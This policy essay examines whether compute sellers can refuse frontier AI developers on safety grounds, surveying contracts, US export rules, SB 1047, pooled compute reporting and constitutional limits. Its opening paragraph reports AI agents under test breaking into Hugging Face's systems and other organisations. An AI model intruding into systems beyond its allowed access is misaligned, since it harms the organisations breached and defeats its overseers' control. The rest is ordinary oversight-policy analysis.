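In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as OpenAI acknowledged in its incident report. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three organisations during tests. A compute seller could have responded by requiring stronger isolation for test systems or an outside review before the next large training run. It is unclear whether any seller did.

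Some sellers' contracts gave them little legal power to insist. CoreWeave could not have suspended OpenAI over the break-in, and SpaceX could not yet give notice to Anthropic. But a seller using AWS's standard terms could have acted immediately.

It is unclear whether any seller has refused a frontier developer on safety grounds. Musk has said that SpaceX could reclaim its compute if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity, but he was describing what SpaceX might do. When Microsoft let OpenAI buy compute from other providers, its visible reasons were commercial.

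A lack of known refusals is weak evidence that none have happened. When a seller cuts off a live service, users notice and the customer may sue, as Parler did. When a seller turns down an order during negotiations, both companies have reason to keep quiet. The developer does not want investors to hear that a supplier considered it dangerous, and the seller does not want other customers to worry that they will be refused too. If sellers had refused 30 AI developers on safety grounds, and each refusal had an independent 2% chance of becoming public, there would be about a 55% chance that none had become public.

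Private pressure, such as Microsoft could have put on OpenAI, would not show up as a refusal either. Outsiders may see little of how sellers restrict customers. Nvidia's reported limit on Chinese business, for example, was a verbal instruction that became public only when people spoke to a newspaper.

The famous cases are also a poor sample of sellers' decisions. Journalists covered Parler and Unit 8200 because a riot and a war had already made the customers controversial, and that same attention put pressure on AWS and Microsoft to act. Sellers probably refuse less readily without public attention. The sample also leaves out every time a seller had doubts about a customer and served it anyway, so we can't use it to estimate how often doubts lead to a refusal.

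These cases provide even less evidence about the effect of competition. To measure that effect, researchers would need to know which orders had worried a seller, how many other sellers could have taken each one, and what the seller decided. A seller that accepts an order has no reason to publish its doubts. A regulator could collect this information by requiring sellers to report safety-related refusals and the concerns they overruled, at least for orders above a compute threshold.

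## Legal duties that would bind every seller

If a law made every seller refuse the same customers, a customer refused by one seller could not go to a rival. It could also overcome some of the limits in sellers' contracts. CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI does not allow it to suspend service on its own judgement that a model is dangerous, but does allow it to do so when a regulator makes a legally binding demand. A law would therefore work under that contract if it let a regulator give such orders, but might not if it only encouraged sellers to use their own judgement.

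The table lists the main attempts to put duties on sellers and a European proposal that would affect the number of sellers. Only the November 2026 export rule is in force, and it is meant to keep computing power from Chinese companies.

| Measure | Sellers covered | Threshold | What sellers must do | Aim | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 and the 2024 Commerce proposal | US clouds and their resellers | None for identity checks; Commerce would set one for training reports | Verify foreign customers and report their large training runs | Preventing foreign cyberattacks | Order repealed; proposal apparently never made final |
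| California's SB 1047 | Operators of large computing clusters | Enough compute for a model above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Identify customers, ask about their plans, be able to shut them down | AI safety | Vetoed in 2024 |
| Remote Access Security Act | Sellers of remote access to export-controlled chips | Left to Commerce | Get a licence where Commerce requires one | Keeping chips from China and other adversaries | Passed by the House; still before the Senate in mid-November |
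| November 2026 export rule | Anyone holding controlled chips abroad | Capacity of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips | Get a licence to serve certain foreign companies | Keeping chips from China and other adversaries | In force |
| EU Cloud and AI Development Act | EU-based clouds, mainly as beneficiaries | None reported | No reported duty to check customers | European independence | Proposed |

### Checks on foreign customers

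In January 2021, Donald Trump told the Commerce Department to propose rules that would make US cloud companies verify the identities of their foreign customers. Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 added a duty to report foreign customers who train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The Bureau of Industry and Security, Commerce's export-control agency, proposed rules for both duties in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the first detailed US proposal of this kind.

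The proposal covered US companies of any size that rent out basic computing resources, including whole servers reserved for one customer. Each company would have to collect every customer's name, address, source of payment, email address, telephone number and IP addresses, but verify identities only for foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners. Egan and Heim's scheme also included official identity numbers, but the bureau left these out because public comments had convinced it that checking them would be unduly burdensome and unnecessary.

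A seller would also have to report to Commerce when it knew that a transaction could allow a foreign customer to train a model with dangerous cyber capabilities. "Knowledge" would include awareness that this was highly probable, and the bureau would infer knowledge if a seller wilfully avoided the facts. The bureau proposed no training compute threshold for this duty, but the Secretary of Commerce would later set technical conditions, which could include one, and update them as the technology changed.

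The proposal's "special measures" could have required sellers to turn customers away, which neither of these duties did. After an investigation, the Secretary could have banned or restricted accounts for a foreign person with a pattern of malicious cyber activity, or for customers in a country where such activity was common. One order could have applied to every US seller, so that all of them refused the same customers, which competing sellers find hard to sustain by themselves. But the power covered only malicious cyber activity, so the Secretary could not have used it against a developer for poor safety practices.

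After returning to office, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 (Lu 2025, *Compute Monitoring*). The revocation, on 20 January 2025, removed the order behind the training reports, but the identity checks rest on Trump's own 2021 order. Commerce does not appear to have finalized either requirement. *Closing the Remote Access Loop* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, spring 2026) noted that cloud companies had no binding obligation to verify their customers or share what they knew with the government.

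### California's bill for domestic developers

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, came closer to a safety duty on compute sellers because it covered domestic as well as foreign customers. Most of the bill concerned developers, but it would also have required operators of large computing clusters to have written procedures for any customer using enough compute to train a model covered by the bill. Covered models were broadly those trained with more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute.

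California's SB 1047 would have imposed duties on operators of computing clusters when a customer used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill. The operator would have had to identify the customer, ask about its business purpose and assess whether it intended to train such a model. It would also have needed to be able to shut down the customer's computing resources promptly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

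Even SB 1047 would not have required an operator to refuse a developer with a dangerous model. The bill made the developer responsible for deciding whether a model was safe enough. The operator's duties would mainly have helped the state find out who was training large models and given it a way to stop one.

### Export controls on rented chips

Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that cloud companies had worked for nearly 20 years on the understanding that renting out computing power was not an export. A Chinese company that could not legally buy advanced chips could therefore rent them in another country. As controls on sales to China tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

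The Remote Access Security Act would let the Bureau of Industry and Security require licences for remote access and punish violations. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* reports that it had not passed the Senate by 17 November. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

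Without waiting for the Act, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. Anyone sending advanced chips to a data centre now needs a licence if the data centre will give a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

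The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the bureau's measure of chip power. TechCrunch equated this to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The threshold is based on capacity rather than total operations, so the length of the rental does not matter. At the utilisation in Heim and colleagues' example, 750 H100s would need almost 20 years to reach 10^26 operations. The rule therefore applies to customers far too small to be training frontier models.

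The duty also covers more companies than the 2024 proposal would have. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the duty applies to whoever possesses or is responsible for the chips, even a data-centre operator that had no part in importing them. Data centres that US companies run abroad are not exempt. An operator also needs a licence if it starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold after the chips arrive, and an operator that was already doing so has 90 days to get one.

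A data centre that fails to check its customers may also lose access to new chips. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters must keep records of a foreign data centre's customer checks, including who owns those customers. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before shipping.

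This rule is the clearest current example of a law that reduces undercutting. Before it, a Malaysian data centre that turned away a large Chinese customer could expect a competitor to take the order. Now the competitor needs a licence too. It is too early to tell how well the rule works. The bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

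The rule does little for AI safety in the broader sense. The bureau is worried about military and intelligence uses, including better weapons and cyber-espionage. The rule covers Chinese developers but not American ones, regardless of how careful they are, because coverage depends on where a developer or its parent has its headquarters.

The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. The bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers, and WilmerHale questions whether the bureau has the authority for every part of the rule. If a court found that it does not, sellers that had turned away Chinese customers could again lose them to competitors.

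The National Law Review adds that the bureau now claims remote supply to Chinese companies has broken its rules since 2023. Many sellers had read its earlier guidance as allowing this. A seller that fears this kind of reinterpretation may refuse doubtful customers, including some who pose no danger, before any rule clearly requires it to.

### Europe's plan for more sellers

The European Commission published its proposed Cloud and AI Development Act in June 2026. According to Solicitors Journal (2026), the proposal would expand data-centre capacity in the EU, support AI research and steer public buyers towards European clouds. The Commission aims to make Europe less dependent on foreign suppliers.

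None of these measures would require a seller to check or refuse a customer training a frontier model. If they succeed, they could give that customer more sellers to choose from. As Lu notes, the EU's existing AI Act uses a compute threshold to decide which models face stricter requirements. Those requirements fall on the model's developer, whichever cloud it uses.

### Shenzhen University and AWS

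Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used Nvidia A100 and H100 chips remotely through AWS. US export controls barred Chinese buyers from purchasing these chips directly. Issues in Science and Technology reports that the case came to light only because Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents.

AWS probably broke no rule as lawyers then understood the law, because the bureau did not treat renting out chips as exporting them. AWS may even have known who the user was, since cloud companies probably collect some information about their customers, especially large ones. But AWS had no duty to verify that information or report it to the government. Officials who relied on sellers to notice such customers would have learned nothing until Reuters reported the case.

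The 2024 proposal would have required AWS to verify the university's identity, since that duty had no minimum size. AWS would have had to report the university only if the work could have involved a large model with dangerous cyber capabilities. A threshold designed for frontier training runs would probably have missed an ordinary university account.

The new export rule might not have covered it either. The rule applies when companies export chips or transfer chips that are already abroad. If the university's chips were in an American data centre, the rule would apparently not apply, however many there were.

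The case provides little evidence about whether competition made AWS less careful, since nothing suggests that AWS doubted the university but accepted it for fear of losing the business. It does show how poor a seller's information about its customers can be when no one has to collect it, which leaves the seller unable to refuse a customer over facts it doesn't know.

### Who would escape the duty

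The largest gap in the federal measures is their coverage of American developers. Under the 2024 proposal, OpenAI and Anthropic would have given their sellers basic contact details, but the sellers would not have had to verify those details or report the companies' training runs. The export rule does not cover either company's own training. A US seller that worries about a US developer therefore still has to decide for itself what to do.

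Foreign sellers are harder to include. Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposed Rule* notes that the 2024 proposal did not on its face apply to them. The Bureau of Industry and Security also excluded foreign subsidiaries of US cloud companies, after several companies argued that including them would go beyond the 2021 order. Others warned that the threat of special measures would send foreign customers to foreign clouds.

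The export rule avoids much of this problem because it applies to any seller that uses controlled chips. A Malaysian seller that wants to use them has to obey, even if it has no American owner or office. This gives the United States influence over foreign sellers as long as they have no good alternative to US technology. A safety law could use the same method, but other governments might object more strongly to American rules about how their developers train models than to American rules about Chinese access.

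Some foreign sellers will also have local duties. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports. A US licensing policy in the Federal Register requires recipients of certain chips licensed for China to run strict customer checks to prevent unauthorised remote access. US officials would probably struggle to check how well a company inside China does this.

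Resellers can hide the final user from the company that owns the chips, as Microsoft may when it resells neoclouds' capacity. The 2024 proposal addressed this by counting US resellers as sellers too. Foreign resellers would have had to verify their customers and report large training runs to their US supplier, which would have forwarded the reports to Commerce.

The export rule also covers access through an intermediary, so a company has to find out who ultimately benefits from the compute. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) warns that a customer's name, a shipping address and a signed statement of intended use may no longer be enough.

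Anthropic plans to lease chips and place them in other companies' data centres. The 2024 proposal would probably not have covered a landlord that supplies only a building and power, because such a landlord does not provide computing resources. The export rule would be harder to avoid by dividing a cloud company's work among several businesses, because it covers whoever possesses or is responsible for the chips.

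A law that covered only compute sales would miss three of the five largest frontier developers, which train mainly on their own companies' chips. It would also give the others a reason to build their own data centers.

### Adding up a customer's orders

No single seller can measure a customer's total compute if the customer buys from several. The remedy is pooled reporting, in which every seller sends its records to one authority that adds them up. Suppose a developer uses 40% of a compute threshold at one seller, 35% at another and 30% at a third. The authority would find that the developer had reached 105% of the threshold, even though its usage at each seller was well below it.

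Sellers can't sensibly report every customer who rents a chip, so the law would need a lower limit at which reporting begins. If there are n sellers and each reports only customers that use at least f operations, a customer can use almost n × f operations without appearing in any report. To be sure of at least one report before the customer reaches the full threshold T, the law needs

f ≤ T/n

Once one report arrives, the authority can ask the other sellers for their records on the same customer.

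If T is 10^26 operations and there are ten sellers, reporting must start at 10^25 operations, roughly what 6,000 H100s do in 90 days. With 40 sellers, it must start at a quarter of that, or about 1,500 H100s running for the same period. As the number of sellers grows, the reporting limit falls and the authority receives reports on more innocent customers. Competition therefore makes supervision more expensive even when the law binds every seller and all of them comply.

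The authority also has to be able to tell when several accounts belong to the same customer. A developer might order through subsidiaries with different names, so sellers would have to identify who owns and controls each one and record this in a common format. Sellers would also have to report on the same schedule, because a developer could train at one seller in March and another in April.

Such a file would be very sensitive because it would show how much compute each developer was buying and when. A competitor might use it to work out that a new model was coming, and foreign intelligence services would want to steal it. But sellers would send their records to the government rather than to each other, which should cause fewer problems under antitrust law.

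One of the export rule's two small steps in this direction is to add up a company's access across "linked" data centres, which share work over a network and operate as a single system. The rule counts access through unlinked sellers separately. A Chinese company could apparently rent the equivalent of 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated sellers and stay below the threshold with each, although 7,000 scattered chips would be a poor substitute for one cluster.

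The rule also requires monthly reports on chips that companies send without a licence to US-owned users in five countries the bureau considers risky. According to Legal 500, these reports list the parties and the quantity and power of the chips. The bureau will have a central record of where many chips are, but not of what customers do with them.

### Privacy and the Constitution

Collecting this information raises privacy concerns. Issues in Science and Technology argues that customer checks would not show the government what users store or run in the cloud, and that similar checks by banks do not amount to surveillance of everyone's finances.

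The reply is strong for names and billing records but weaker for anything that requires a seller to look inside a customer's work. Lu draws a similar line under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches. Courts have given less protection to information that a person hands to a business, so the government may be able to collect figures on compute use. Lu argues that this reasoning does not extend to encrypted content, because customers who encrypt their data can still reasonably expect privacy.

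A company that searches its customers' data for the government can also count as the government's agent. Lu thinks this may happen if the company has no independent purpose for the monitoring. A compute seller has an independent purpose for counting chip-hours because it bills for them. It has no comparable purpose for reading a developer's training data, so a law requiring it to read that data would be much easier to challenge.

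Lu's other concern is the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to force people to speak. Requiring sellers to disclose routine figures is probably acceptable. Requiring them to give subjective opinions about a customer is more doubtful, and Lu argues that making them write tools to break their own encryption would probably be unconstitutional. The encryption problem could easily arise, because Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer services designed to prevent even their own staff from seeing customers' data.

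The 2024 proposal might have run into these limits. Under it, sellers would have reported models partly according to their capabilities, without any explanation of who would determine those capabilities or how. Lu points out that a seller might have had to examine the model or its training data to comply. A reporting threshold based on a fixed number of operations avoids this, but it doesn't show whether a model is dangerous.

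The duties that are easiest to defend in court, such as checking customers' names and counting computing operations, provide no direct evidence about safety. A law could instead require developers to show test results to an independent auditor, and require sellers to stop serving a developer only when a regulator tells them the developer has failed. Sellers would then not have to inspect the model or write an opinion of it.

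### The cost to smaller sellers

Most companies that commented on early plans for the 2024 proposal expected it to be burdensome, and many worried that compliance would be expensive. The expense would be hardest on small sellers, because they cannot spread it over millions of customers.

The bureau tried to limit the cost. Sellers could design their own checks to suit their size and customers, as long as they met minimum standards. A US reseller could adopt its supplier's programme if the supplier agreed. Sellers that followed good security practices could apply for an exemption from the identity checks. The bureau also expected to give companies a year to comply with any final rule.

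Some commenters opposed exemptions. Their objection has some merit for gatekeeping, because a developer refused by one seller will look for whichever capable seller has the fewest duties. Exempting sellers with few staff or low revenue would be risky, because a young company can have few employees and a very large data centre. Exempting sellers with too few chips for frontier AI development would be safer.

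The threshold probably matters more to small sellers than the paperwork details do. At 10^26 operations, most of them would never have a customer to report. The export rule's limit of about 750 H100s is so low that even a small neocloud may have to ask its larger customers who owns them. WilmerHale notes that the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era export rule that the government never enforced and has now withdrawn, would have let companies export more than twice that amount without a licence.

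### Regulating developers instead

If the danger comes from how a developer trains or tests its models, a government could regulate the developer rather than the sellers. Frontier developers are very few, and they know far more about their models than any seller does. A duty on developers also covers the compute they own as well as the compute they rent. California has since taken this approach in SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier AI, which places duties on developers and drops SB 1047's duties for cluster operators.

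The order that took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026 also reportedly went to Anthropic itself, so the government did not have to persuade Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX to act together, and Anthropic could not avoid the order by changing clouds. Anthropic disabled both models the same day. Any scheme that works through sellers would probably be slower for a finished model from a known and cooperative company.

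But the order concerned who could use two released models, not whether Anthropic could train another. The government also acted after Amazon, a compute seller, told officials about a flaw. And a government can give an order only to a developer it knows about and can reach. Officials might first notice a little-known company training a dangerous model when it places a very large order for chips.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, an order to the developer can't take them back. Solicitors Journal compares this to the US attempt to restrict encryption in the 1990s, which failed as the technology became freely available around the world. It adds that frontier models usually still need data-centre hardware to run, so compute sellers might keep some control over published models after the developer has lost it. That control would disappear if equally capable models could run on equipment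 a criminal group could afford.

A November 2026 proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), would get much more information from developers to check whether AI companies that promise to slow down are doing so. Each company would log all the compute it uses, including who started each job, on which chips and with what data. It would then separate work that makes models more capable from other work, such as serving customers.

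The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. In one of Dean and Larsen's illustrations, a company that slows down reduces its capability research from 66% of its compute to 20% and uses 51% to serve customers. Sellers could not produce these figures, because they might be able to distinguish training from serving users, but not safety research from an experiment meant to make the next model more capable.

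Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method would fail against a company determined to cheat. With extra safeguards, they think an auditor could keep the error to about 6%. The two forms of cheating that worry them most are using outside compute that never appears in the company's log and labelling capability research as something else.

Sellers' records could help an auditor find compute that a developer hasn't declared. Suppose a developer declares 500 million H100-hours for a quarter, all of it rented, but its sellers' reports add up to 560 million. The auditor could then ask about the other 60 million, which is nearly half of what a run of 10^26 operations takes in Heim and colleagues' example. Sellers would need only their billing records for this, and none would have to risk a contract by judging its customer.

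A regulator might still need the sellers if a developer ignored an order to stop. The regulator could then order all of them to suspend service to the developer at the same time, so none would lose the customer to a competitor by obeying. If the developer was training in its own data centre, the regulator would have to rely on the courts or the building's power supplier.
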